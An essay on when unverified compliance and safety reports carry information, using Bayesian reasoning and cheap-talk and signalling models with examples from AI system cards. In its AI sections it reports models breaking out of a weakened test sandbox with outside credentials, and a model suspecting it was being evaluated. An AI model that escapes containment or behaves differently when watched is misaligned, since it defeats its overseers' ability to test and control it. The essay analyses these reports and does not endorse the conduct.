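# When cheap, unverified compliance and safety reports carry information

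## What makes a compliance report informative

A compliance report is an organisation's account of its own conduct, given to a regulator, customers or the public. Factories report their emissions, banks report on their internal controls, and AI companies publish how they tested their models for dangerous abilities. Many such reports cost little to produce, and often nobody outside the organisation verifies them. Readers must therefore decide how much to believe an organisation that benefits from a favourable report.

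On September 1, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic described its tests and assessed alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low". What does someone without access to the model learn from a report that amounts to "we tested the model and found the risk low"?

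To judge how informative a compliance report from Anthropic is, a reader needs to know whether Anthropic is honest and what it would have published if its testing had been poor.

### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Model cards were originally short notes on what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) dates the proposal to 2018 and credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. The documents have grown a good deal since. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's publications about that model, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model card was 14 pages long and the separate safety report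 217. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, the model's ability to improve AI systems, and safeguards.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at each risk level. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to test its models against thresholds of catastrophic risk and publish the findings. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, at intervals, a Risk Report covering all its models. Anthropic also reports there that it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. California now requires some of this publishing under SB 53.

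### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the theorem on how evidence should change a probability, gives "informative" an exact sense. Call the organisation's conduct good or bad, and express belief as odds, so that a 70% belief in good conduct is odds of 7 to 3. Then:

odds of good conduct after the report = odds before × P(report | good conduct) / P(report | bad conduct)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report under good conduct divided by its probability under bad conduct. A ratio of 1 leaves the reader's odds unchanged. A report is informative when its ratio differs from 1, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more a rational reader's belief should change.

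Suppose 1,000 developers file reports, and 700 of them tested their models adequately. Of these 700, 98% (686) report a pass. The other 300 tested badly or hardly at all, but 90% of them (270) also report a pass. Adequate testers therefore filed 686 of the 956 passes, so a pass raises a reader's estimate that the developer tested adequately from 70% to only 71.8%.

If only 30% of the poor testers report a pass and the other numbers stay the same, those testers account for 90 passes. The total is then 776 passes, of which 686 are deserved, so belief that a pass is deserved rises to 88.4%.

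| | 90% of poor testers report a pass | 30% of poor testers report a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.09 | 3.27 |
| Belief in adequate testing after a pass | 71.8% | 88.4% |
| Belief after any other report | 31.8% | 6.3% |

The adequate testers did the same thing in both columns, and the document could be the same word for word. The columns differ only in what the poor testers do. Economists say that senders pool when good and bad ones send the same report, and separate when their reports differ. The developers in the left-hand column come close to pooling. Economic models of strategic communication examine why poor testers would not always claim a pass.

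In the bottom row, where nearly everyone reports a pass, a report of anything else lowers belief from 70% to 32%. This follows because beliefs averaged over all possible reports, weighted by how likely each report is, must equal the prior belief. For the same reason, belief after a pass can never exceed the prior divided by the share of filers who report a pass. With a prior of 70% and a pass rate of 95.6%, that ceiling is 73.2%, even if every adequate tester reports a pass. So a reader who knows only the overall pass rate can tell that a single pass provides little information.

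Ten independent passing reports with a ratio of 1.09 each would raise belief from 70% to about 85%. Ten from one developer would raise it less because they are not independent. A developer that passes itself without proper testing this year will probably do so next year. Sometimes a developer explicitly bases one report on another. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 "very low" partly because it had given Fable 5 that rating and had found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5, so the later rating largely repeats the earlier one.

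Nobody knows the ratio for Anthropic's "low", but there are reasons to think it is modest. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible". Opus 5 got "very low" in July 2026 and Mythos 5.1 got "low" in September. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave "low" again. A developer that judged the risk high would presumably not release the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Readers of system cards would therefore see favourable grades whether the testing behind them was thorough or thin.

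Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" is better evidence than either grade alone. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A company that wanted only to reassure readers would have had little reason to volunteer a worse grade. But the disclosures came first, so readers who knew about them learned little more from the change.

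### Truth, bias, cost and verifiability

A report can be true without being informative. According to Mowshowitz, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon said that the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model, "satisfied required launch thresholds". If Google launches only models that satisfy its thresholds, that sentence is true of every model it launches and can't help readers tell a safer one from a more dangerous one. Experienced readers seem to know this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's card for its next model, Mowshowitz (2026) skipped the many passages that "look exactly the way you would expect".

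A false report can still be informative. If a developer always reports half of its true failure rate and everyone knows it, readers can double the figure to get the true rate. Bias destroys information when its size is unknown or varies from filer to filer. It also destroys information when it gives different cases the same value. If developers whose true grades are "low", "moderate" and "high" all write "low", readers cannot recover the difference. Mowshowitz complained that Google switched between older Gemini models when comparing them with Argon, so that Argon always came out ahead. Readers cannot correct for a bias like that because its size isn't fixed.

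The filing cost of a report is what it takes to produce and submit it, whether it is true or false. The lying cost is the extra cost of filing a false report rather than a true one. A 217-page safety report is expensive to file, but a careless developer with enough staff could fill 217 pages too, and an expense that falls equally on good and bad filers doesn't help readers tell them apart. A single sentence can have a low filing cost and a high lying cost. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that external testing by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own rating of the risk from automated AI research. If that statement had been false, METR could have publicly contradicted it the same day.

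"Unverified" is also easy to confuse with "unverifiable." No independent party has checked an unverified report, though someone may be able to later, whereas nobody could check an unverifiable one. Most of what a developer learns from in-house tests is unverified, but the records exist. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists what companies could show outside evaluators, up to full transcripts of internal evaluations. Evaluators could use the transcripts to confirm the reported results or spot a misleading method. Transcripts can contain hazardous information, so the paper suggests that companies redact what is not essential to the result.

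A grade such as "low" is harder to check, because no transcript contains the right answer. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section gave it as "very low". The correction made the two passages consistent, but outside readers had no measurement of the model that they could have used to find the error.

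The argument behind a grade is easier to check than the grade itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists limitations, such as the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company believes. Outsiders can challenge each claim separately, and they can check more when the developer has committed to a number. In November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively accepted Anthropic's "low" grade for misalignment, though he called such marginal judgments ultimately "a function of vibes". But he flatly rejected Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. He could compare that finding with METR's recent estimate that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9,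 and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, which Mowshowitz judged reasonably close in capability, so the question remains open, but further evidence could settle it.

### Four kinds of report

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reporting scheme for AI developers that sorted safety information into three subjects: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. How much a reader learns depends more on a statement's form than on its subject, and four forms recur.

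**A measured quantity** is a number that could have come out otherwise. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5 in 39%. Each possible value has its own likelihood ratio, so a number can distinguish many more cases than a pass can. Had Anthropic set a pass mark at 50% and published only the result, all three models would have passed. The 3.1% figure may not describe the model's behaviour outside the test, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being evaluated.

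In a certificate of compliance, the filer reports only whether it met a standard. Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 does not cross the "CB-2" threshold is an example. A model crosses CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical or biological weapons. How much a reader learns from a certificate depends on where the threshold is and how clearly the filer has defined it. When Anthropic made the same finding for Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agreed but asked what higher score would have triggered the threshold.

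**A narrative of practices** describes what the organisation does, and most of its information is in the details. OpenAI's account of how it manages risk is largely narrative. It covers sandboxes, virtual machines, monitoring, and a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. Almost any developer could write that it protects its systems in layers. But OpenAI also wrote that it had cut its research cluster off from the internet, a much more specific claim that a single network log could refute.

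**An admission of a violation** is a statement that the filer broke a rule or that a safeguard failed. An organisation that has done nothing wrong has almost no reason to confess, so the likelihood ratio is close to zero and the reader should believe the confession. Kolt and colleagues asked for this kind of material, including near misses and cases in which a developer's procedures "were not effective or were not adopted". System cards more often contain something milder, an unfavourable result. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated. That result is credible because it reflects badly on the model, but it is not an admission of a violation.

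### Which question the report answers

The same report can be strong evidence on one question and uninformative on another. OpenAI wrote that it continuously has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research sandboxes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of developers who run such exercises would write this sentence, as would 5% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio for whether the exercises exist is then 19. But developers would write the sentence equally often whether their exercises caught the weak points or missed them, so the ratio for whether the procedure works is 1. To judge whether it works, a reader needs other facts, such as how many attempts the models made, how many succeeded and what OpenAI did next.

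Counts of what developers disclose have the same limit. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories of information in over 90% of them, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. Readers learn almost nothing about a developer from a technical section that nearly everyone includes. They could learn more from a safety section, since many developers omit it, but only if careful developers include it more often than careless ones, which the counts alone don't establish. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. It explained in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it was assessing the transparency and verifiability of the documentation and had not evaluated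 the models themselves.

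## What costless, uncheckable claims can convey

The example of the 1,000 developers did not explain why a poor tester would ever hold back from claiming a pass. It might do so because a false claim would be expensive or somebody might check it. Even without those deterrents, a claim can convey information if the sender and the reader want similar enough things. Economists found this by studying cheap talk, which is communication that is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified.

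*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to a company with one demanding job and one undemanding job. The company doesn't know her ability. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that didn't match her ability, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the company learns nothing from the claim.

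### The Crawford-Sobel model

Between these extremes, the sender wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. The standard model of this case is the Crawford-Sobel model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender knows a fact, called the state, that the reader does not, and chooses a message. The reader then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose the sender is a chemical plant and the state is its safety, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reader is a regulator who decides how much freedom to give the plant, on the same scale. The regulator wants the plant's freedom to equal s, while the plant wants it to equal s + b. The regulator knows b, the plant's bias.

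If the regulator believed exact figures, a plant with s = 0.5 and b = 0.1 would report 0.6, and if the regulator subtracted 0.1 from every report, the plant would report 0.7. The regulator therefore can't rely on exact figures. Farrell and Rabin point out that this problem comes from assuming messages must be precise. If only a few messages are available and each covers a wide range, the smallest possible exaggeration may be bigger than the plant wants. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the plant divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval it is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is still true.

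The intervals are easy to calculate if every value of s is equally likely and each side's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one it wants. Dean (2017) works through the algebra in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. The cut points between intervals are labelled s₁, s₂ and so on, with endpoints s₀ = 0 and s_N = 1.

1. A regulator who knows only that s is between two cut points chooses the midpoint.
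2. A plant exactly at a cut point must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above. Otherwise plants just beside the cut would switch messages. So the plant's preferred action, sᵢ + b, must be halfway between the two midpoints.
3. Rearranging that condition gives (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) = (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) + 4b. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b.
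4. If the lowest interval has length x, the N lengths add up to Nx + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since x has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so there can be at most two intervals. The lower one has length 0.3. Plants therefore report "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the regulator responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A plant at 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. The regulator's uncertainty, measured by variance, falls to 0.3³ + 0.7³ = 0.37 of its original value.

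| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cut points | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Reports become vaguer as the news gets better, because the intervals get longer towards the top. With b = 0.05, the least safe plants report a range 0.13 wide and the safest report a range 0.53 wide. In *Cheap Talk*, a lecture on company disclosure, Smith notes that a firm in this model gives more precise information when it performs poorly. A vague favourable report is not in itself a sign of bad conduct, since a mildly biased filer with excellent conduct would send one too.

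The regulator allows for the plant's bias, so the plant gains nothing from it on average and does worse than if it could commit itself to reporting s exactly. With b = 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 under that commitment. The plant cannot make that commitment in cheap talk, and it would have a reason to inflate its figures if the regulator trusted them to be exact.

The table shows the most that plants can convey. There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which they convey nothing. If the regulator ignores all reports, plants have no reason to make them depend on the facts, and if the reports don't depend on the facts, the regulator is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd where people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why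 the speaker would want them to believe it. Their argument seems less reassuring for a standard form that companies fill in by copying last year's wording.

### Senders who always want to look safe

A plant with a small bias doesn't want unlimited freedom, perhaps because it would end up running processes it can't handle. But many filers, such as companies that want an approval or want to avoid an inspection, would like the regulator to think they are as safe as possible, whatever the facts.

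Cheap talk cannot change the regulator's action in that case, and Smith gives a short proof. If two messages led to different actions, every company, safe or unsafe, would send the one that led to the action it preferred. So all the messages that companies actually send must lead to the same action, which is the one the regulator would have taken without any message.

Messages can still carry information that doesn't change the regulator's action. Suppose plants with safety below 0.2 or above 0.8 report "unusual" and the rest report "typical". Both groups have an average safety of 0.5, so a regulator who responds only to the average treats them alike, and no plant has a reason to lie. But if the regulator worried about the worst cases and treated "unusual" plants more harshly, every plant would report "typical".

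The proof depends on the filer wanting the better action in every case, and even a limited exception matters. In another of Smith's examples, the reader can only say yes or no. Suppose a regulator approves a plant if its expected safety is above 0.5, and the plant's operator wants approval only if its safety is above 0.2, because below that the operator fears an accident. Operators of plants above 0.2 then ask for approval. The average safety of these plants is 0.6, so the regulator approves them all. It avoids the worst 20% of plants but approves the other 80%, when it would approve only 50% if it knew each plant's safety. The operator's bias is 0.3, which would prevent all communication if the regulator could choose any level of freedom.

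### Comparing several risks

Most safety filings cover more than one risk, so a sender can convey information by comparing the risks, even if it wants to look good on all of them. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010) that such comparisons can be credible.

Suppose an AI developer has safeguards against cyberattacks and against biological weapons, and the quality of each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A reader with no other information estimates both at 1/2. If the developer says which is better, the reader raises that estimate to 2/3 and lowers the other to 1/3. A developer that cares equally about both estimates gets the same total either way, so it has no incentive to lie. This doesn't work for a report on a single safeguard, because however the scale is divided, some messages produce a higher estimate than others, and the developer would send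 the most favorable one whether or not it was true.

Costless, uncheckable claims can benefit both the sender and the receiver. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a salesperson with two products raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 by saying which is better, and the customer makes a better choice. Their earlier paper (2007) gives conditions under which a sender can credibly rank many issues, or sort them into categories, as a stock analyst does with "buy" and "sell".

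The sender's claims can be informative even if it doesn't care equally about each risk. Suppose it cares four times as much about looking safe on cyberattacks. If we apply the paper's construction to the same two safeguards, a claim to be stronger on cyberattacks raises the reader's cyber estimate only from 0.50 to 0.56 and lowers the biological estimate to 0.26. A claim to be stronger on biological weapons raises the biological estimate to 0.74 and lowers the cyber estimate to 0.44. The reader discounts the claim the sender would prefer to make until both claims are equally attractive to the sender.

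With N risks, a sender with linear preferences can reveal almost everything about N−1 dimensions, but it would always exaggerate on the remaining one. If the sender cares equally about every risk, that dimension is the overall level of safety. A developer with two terrible safeguards can rank them as truthfully as a developer with two excellent ones. The ranking can help a regulator decide where to send inspectors, but not whether to allow a release.

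Even the ranking can become distorted. Che and colleagues, in *Pandering to Persuade*, studied an adviser and a decision maker who agree about which alternative is best but disagree about when to choose none of them. If some recommendations make the decision maker more willing to act, the adviser has a reason to make them too often. Likewise, a developer facing a regulator that can block its model might name the safeguard that would most reassure the regulator, even if another were better. The reader must also know roughly what the sender cares about, although Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that communication is still possible with some uncertainty about this.

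When several readers decide together, a truthful comparison can leave all of them worse off. In the paper's jury example, some jurors care whether the defendant is guilty and others whether he deserves punishment, and a conviction needs both groups. Suppose each group's chance of voting to convict equals its estimate of how strong the case is on its own issue. The chance of conviction is then 1/4 if the defence lawyer says nothing, but 2/9 if the lawyer says which part of the case is weaker, and the jurors do worse on average. Two agencies that had to agree before blocking a product would have the same problem.

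### Transparent motives

In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study, in general terms, senders whose preferences are known and don't depend on the facts. In equilibrium, every message such a sender uses must be worth the same to it, or it would always send the best one. The sender can make them equal by making its favourite message less informative.

They illustrate this with a think tank advising a lawmaker. One of two reforms is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 if he adopts reform 1, and 0 if he keeps the status quo. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good, and at exactly 75% he is indifferent. Full honesty would fail because the think tank would always recommend reform 2.

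Suppose instead that the think tank always recommends reform 2 when it is good, and also recommends it a third of the time when reform 1 is good. If the think tank recommends reform 2, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure that it is good, and he adopts it half the time. If it recommends reform 1, he is certain that reform 1 is good and always adopts it. Both recommendations are worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to deviate, and it does better than the 0 it would get by saying nothing. The lawmaker benefits only when the think tank recommends reform 1, because when it recommends reform 2 he is indifferent between adopting it and not.

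The same pattern might appear among companies that can apply for either a limited or a full licence. An application for the full licence can be informative if the regulator refuses it often enough to make the limited licence equally attractive. However, the think tank can inform the lawmaker only because the lawmaker would adopt some reform whichever was good, so the think tank always does better by revealing the whole truth than by staying silent. But for a company whose conduct may be bad, the truth can be worse than silence. Any informative set of messages must include one that lowers the regulator's opinion of the company, and if safety is measured on a single scale, the company would never send that message.

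### Two audiences

Companies often have to tell investors and regulators the same thing at the same time. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a sender whom neither audience would believe in private can be credible to both in public, which they call mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

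An AI developer might want investors to believe that its new model is very powerful and regulators to believe that it isn't. The table gives invented values for what the developer gains or loses if each audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

| | Investors | Regulators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is very powerful | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| The model is not very powerful | −1 | +2 | +1 |

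The developer would always claim a powerful model if it spoke only to investors, and always deny having one if it spoke only to regulators. In public it tells the truth, because its total gain from doing so is positive whether or not the model is powerful. This requires impressing investors to be worth more than reassuring regulators when the model is powerful, and less when it isn't. If impressing investors were always worth 3 and reassuring regulators always worth 2, the total gain from telling the truth would be +1 with a powerful model and −1 without one, so the developer would always claim to have one.

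Smith presents a 1994 model by Gigler in which costless, uncheckable claims convey information. A firm is selling shares and also competing with a rival. A report of strong demand raises the share price but encourages the rival to produce more. Firms with stronger demand care more about keeping their own shares, so they care more about getting a good price for those they sell. Private messages to investors or to the rival can't sway them in the firm's favour, but public messages can reveal a range within which demand lies, provided that the firm needs to raise neither too much money nor too little.

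This may help readers judge claims about a model's capabilities. It helps less with claims about safeguards. Investors and regulators would both usually prefer strong safeguards, so the developer wants to make the same claim to each.

A second audience can also destroy honest communication, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. The writer of a reference may be less frank if the candidate will read it. A company might tell an inspector about a near miss in private but leave it out of a report that its customers can read. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that if the sender can certify its statements, mutual discipline disappears, and speaking in public can prevent full disclosure even when the sender would disclose everything to each audience in private.

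### Repeated dealings

A company that files every year may tell the truth now so that readers believe it later. Smith cites a 1985 model of this by Sobel, in which some senders are "honest types" who tell the truth whatever their interests. A dishonest sender can then profit from behaving like an honest one for a while.

How long reputation keeps a company honest depends on how much the company gains by lying and on whether readers discover the lie. Suppose a lie gains a company 10 today. If readers discover it, they stop believing the company, which then loses 3 in every later year. If the company values each year at 90% of the one before, those losses are worth 27 today. The company therefore comes out ahead by lying unless the chance of discovery is above 37%. If the lie gained 30, the company would come out ahead even if discovery were certain. So reputation protects readers least when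 the company has most to gain from a lie, and not at all if the truth never comes out.

A reader who cannot detect individual lies might still limit how many favourable reports they accept. If they know that about seven in ten plants are safe, they could accept only seven favourable reports from a company with ten plants. The company would then have to choose which plants to call safe, and would have no reason to choose the wrong ones if it valued each approval equally. Its reports would again be a comparative claim, and this method works only if the reader already knows the average share of plants that are safe.

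More general results depend on whether the reader, like the sender, stays in the relationship. According to Lipnowski and Ravid, Margaria and Smolin proved a "folk theorem" for the case where both stay, meaning that patient parties can sustain a wide range of outcomes. Best and Quigley found that a lasting sender who faces a series of short-term readers can credibly reveal only which group of states contains the true one, much as in the Crawford-Sobel model.

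### When a better-informed reader learns less

If a regulator that distrusts reports gathers some information of its own, the sender can respond by revealing so much less that the regulator ends up worse off, as Moreno de Barreda (2010) shows in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*.

In her simplest example, the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the sender always wants the action to be 1/3 higher than the state. Without other information, the sender can credibly distinguish 0 from the two higher states. If the state is 0, the sender's ideal action is 1/3. Telling the truth leads to an action of 0, while lying would lead to 3/4, which is further from 1/3.

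Suppose the reader now has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A sender in state 0 who claims a higher state knows that the signal will probably lower the reader's choice. The reader would choose 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.65 with probability 0.3. Both are closer to the sender's preferred 1/3 than 0, which the reader would choose if the sender were honest. The sender therefore lies, and its messages no longer convey any information. Despite the signal, the reader's average squared error rises from 1/24 (about 0.042) to 6/85 (about 0.071).

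The same thing can happen on a continuous scale. When b = 0.05 and the reader has a normally distributed signal with a standard deviation of 0.3, the cut points move from 0.13 and 0.47 to 0.09 and 0.39, which makes the sender's intervals more uneven and less useful. Moreno de Barreda finds that the signal helps the reader only if its standard deviation is below about 0.17. The sender's dislike of risk has the opposite effect, because a vague message leaves more of the decision to a signal the sender can't predict. A sender who dislikes risk enough may reveal more when the reader has a signal.

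This result is a weak argument against inspections. If b is 0.25 or more, the sender reveals nothing anyway, so the reader's own information can only help. The same holds for a filer that always wants to look as safe as possible. The result also concerns a signal that improves the reader's decision without penalizing the sender, whereas an inspection that could expose a false report would also change the sender's incentives.

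### Where real filings differ from cheap talk

All these models assume that the sender knows the truth. A developer may sincerely report a low risk because its tests missed something, and aligning its interests with the reader's wouldn't correct that error. The simpler models also assume that the reader knows exactly how biased the sender is, but a regulator may not know this.

Game-theoretic models of costless claims probably assume too much dishonesty. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. They cite a bargaining experiment in which participants who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for purely self-interested players, and conclude that some people tell the truth despite having a reason to lie. If some companies behave this way, their reports can be informative even where the theory rules it out. But a dishonest company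 can send the same reports, so the reader still has to estimate how common honesty is.

The assumption that lies go unpunished and undetected fits compliance filings worst. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into models where senders can withhold information but not lie, and cheap-talk models, where they can lie without penalty. Many compliance filings belong in neither group, since a company can lie in them but risks a lawsuit, a fine or exposure by a whistleblower.

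For this reason, Smith considers cheap talk a poor description of most public company disclosure, though he notes a gap in the threat of lawsuits. An investor who sues generally has to prove that he relied on the false statement and lost money. If investors already expect exaggeration and discount it correctly, the statement deceives nobody, so they have no case. A regulator that can fine a company for the false statement itself doesn't have to show that anyone believed it.

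## The cost of a false report

If a regulator can fine a company for a false statement, that statement has a potential cost, unlike cheap talk. But a cost makes reports informative only if it is greater for companies with bad conduct.

### Costs that differ between senders

The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition for education and hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and an employer can't tell them apart before hiring. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

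Meeting the education requirement y* raises anyone's wage by 1. It costs the less productive workers y*, so they won't meet it if y* is above 1. It costs the more productive workers only y*/2, so they will meet it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though education adds nothing to productivity in this example. If a unit of education cost both groups the same, either everyone would meet the requirement or no one would.

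The general version of this requirement is the single-crossing condition, which *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as a guarantee that the indifference curves in a family cross at most once. For a safety filing, it means each further step of claimed safety must cost a safer company less than it costs a less safe one. Making the filing more burdensome is not enough. In Spence's example, raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information and costs the productive workers more.

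A filing cost that is the same for every company can separate safe companies from unsafe ones only if they gain different amounts from filing. Suppose an application costs $5 million. A safe plant expects to earn $8 million from approval, and an unsafe plant expects $3 million because an accident will probably close it early. Only the safe plant applies. But if the unsafe plant saves so much on maintenance that it expects $10 million, both apply, and raising the cost to $9 million would keep out only the safe plant.

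### When honesty pays

A company that cares only about money reports honestly if

gain from a false report ≤ (probability of exposure × penalty) + expected reputational and legal losses

If a false report gains a company $20 million and the fine for it is $1 million, the company comes out $19 million ahead even if it is certain to be exposed. It will lie unless it expects to lose at least that much in other ways, such as lawsuits and lost customers. If those losses also depend on exposure, they have to be much larger to deter it when exposure is unlikely.

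| Probability of exposure | Expected fine | Other losses needed if the lie is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $19 million |
| 50% | $0.5 million | $39 million |
| 10% | $0.1 million | $199 million |
| 5% | $0.05 million | $399 million |

At a 10% chance of exposure, a fine ten times as large would only reduce the other losses needed to deter a false report from $199 million to $190 million. Doubling the chance of exposure would reduce them to $99 million. Delay also raises the loss required. If exposure takes three years and the company values a dollar each year at 90% of a dollar the year before, a dollar lost at exposure counts as 73 cents today. Even if exposure were certain, the company would then have to lose $27.4 million in total.

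Some of the other losses are reputational. Spence thought that a reputation for reliable signals could replace signalling costs for senders who are prominent in their market, which job seekers are not. The large AI developers are few and publish often, so they have more reputation to lose than job seekers do. It is unclear whether the reputation at stake in any particular report is worth $199 million to them.

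The inequality also explains why some poor testers would claim a pass and others wouldn't. Suppose the gains from a false pass for the 300 poor testers in the earlier example are spread evenly between zero and $40 million. If the expected cost of lying is $4 million, 90% of them claim a pass and the likelihood ratio is 1.09. If it is $28 million, only 30% do, and the ratio is 3.27.

### Exaggeration when lies are costly

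So far a report has been either true or false, but a company can also exaggerate a little. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik adds a lying cost to the Crawford-Sobel model. The plant again knows its safety, from 0 to 1, and wants the regulator to act as if the plant were safer by b. The lying cost lowers the plant's payoff by k times the squared distance between the safety it claims and the truth. With k = 1, an exaggeration of 0.1 lowers the payoff as much as a regulator's decision that is 0.1 away from the one the plant wants.

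Let b be 0.25, at which cheap talk conveys nothing, and let k be 1.

1. If the regulator believed every figure, a plant at 0.3 could claim 0.31. The lie would cost it 0.0001 and the better decision would be worth about 0.005. Complete honesty is therefore not an equilibrium.
2. Plants exaggerate until going further would cost as much as it gains. A plant at 0.3 reports 0.52 and a plant at 0.5 reports 0.74. The regulator knows this and translates the figures back.
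3. Plants near the top run out of scale. Every plant above about 0.66 reports a perfect 1, and the regulator treats them all as 0.83.

The low types separate while the high types pool. Kartik proves that such an equilibrium exists for any positive lying cost. He focuses on it partly because it passes a standard test of whether readers' beliefs are plausible. Solving his equations for b = 0.25 shows how much the lying cost matters.

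| Lying cost k | Plants that reveal their exact safety | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% |
| 0.1 | below 0.12 | 33% |
| 0.25 | below 0.28 | 62% |
| 1 | below 0.66 | 96% |
| 4 | below 0.90 | 99.9% |

A moderate lying cost can make a worthless report very informative, even though nearly every figure in it is false. An exaggerated report doesn't indicate unusual dishonesty here. A plant at 0.3 that reported 0.3 would be worse off, because the regulator would take it for a plant at 0.13.

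A stronger motive to exaggerate weakens these results. If b is 1, even the least safe plant wants the regulator to treat it as perfectly safe. Reports then reveal nothing about safety for lying costs up to k = 0.75, and at k = 1 only plants with safety below about 0.09 reveal how safe they are. Many compliance filers are probably closer to this case than to b = 0.25.

The plant may prefer that lying be costly, even though it then bears the cost of exaggerations that fool nobody. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), a sender is better off with informative, costly reports than with pooling if its average motive to mislead is small compared with the reader's uncertainty about that motive. If the average motive is large, the sender may prefer pooling to a small lying cost. Companies with little motive to mislead might therefore support penalties for false reports.

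### Why "low risk" attracts so many filers

In Kartik's model, pooling happens at the top of the scale, and a label such as "low risk" extends the top to cover a large part of the scale. Suppose the form has only two boxes, "low risk" and "not low risk", and "low risk" is true of plants above 0.6. As before, b is 0.25 and k is 1, and the size of a lie is the distance from the plant's true safety level to the nearest level at which the label would be true. A plant at 0.55 can then get the same label as the safest plants in the industry with a lie of only 0.05, which costs it 0.0025.

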